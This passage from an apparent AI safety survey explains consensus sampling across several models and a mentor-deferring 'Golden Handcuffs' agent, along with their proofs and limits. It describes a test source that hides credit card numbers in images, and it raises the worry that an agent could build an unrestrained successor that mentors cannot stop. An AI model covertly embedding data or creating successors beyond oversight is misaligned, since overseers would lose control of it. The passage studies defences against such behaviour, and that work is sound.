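The pessimistic imitator is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small collection of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical method based on a similar idea. The method draws an output from one of several models at random and computes its probability under each model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. For example, if two of three models each do harm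 once in a million outputs, then setting s = 2 and R = 4 keeps the harm rate to at most 4 in a million, whatever the third model does.

In a test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. With up to four attempts, the method returned a picture for all 30 prompts, and none contained a hidden number. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed completely. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The method would then rarely answer. Models that imitate the same people from the same data might overlap more, but they could also make the same mistakes in new situations.

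### Using uncertainty as a brake

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) base a safety mechanism on the argument about unprecedented events. Their agent uses its own predictions to maximize reward, but hands control to a trusted mentor whenever those predictions become too pessimistic. It has no KL budget and doesn't need to imitate anyone.

All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue. When a simple event E happens for the first time, however, the data can't rule out programs that predict a reward of −L from then on. If these hold a share u of the total weight, the agent's expected reward is at most

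1 − (L + 1) · u.

This falls to −1, the threshold for calling the mentor, once u reaches 2/(L + 1). The same calculation applies to an action that would itself trigger E, so the agent avoids that action. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the complexity of E in bits and C is a constant.

For simple events, this is much stronger than a KL guarantee. But many catastrophes may have no short description, and each extra bit of description doubles the L required. If the mentors are short programs, which human mentors are unlikely to be, then "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event, so the agent never takes such an action.

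The agent also hands control to a mentor at random to learn from them, with a probability that falls to 1% by step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. But their bound on the total shortfall grows with the square of L. With L at 2^20, which covers events only up to 20 bits including the constant, the bound guarantees nothing until after about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but there are no experiments yet.

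Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable, and that it avoids beneficial new events as well as dangerous ones. It might also build a successor that lacks this restraint, and a mentor who later took control could be unable to stop that successor.
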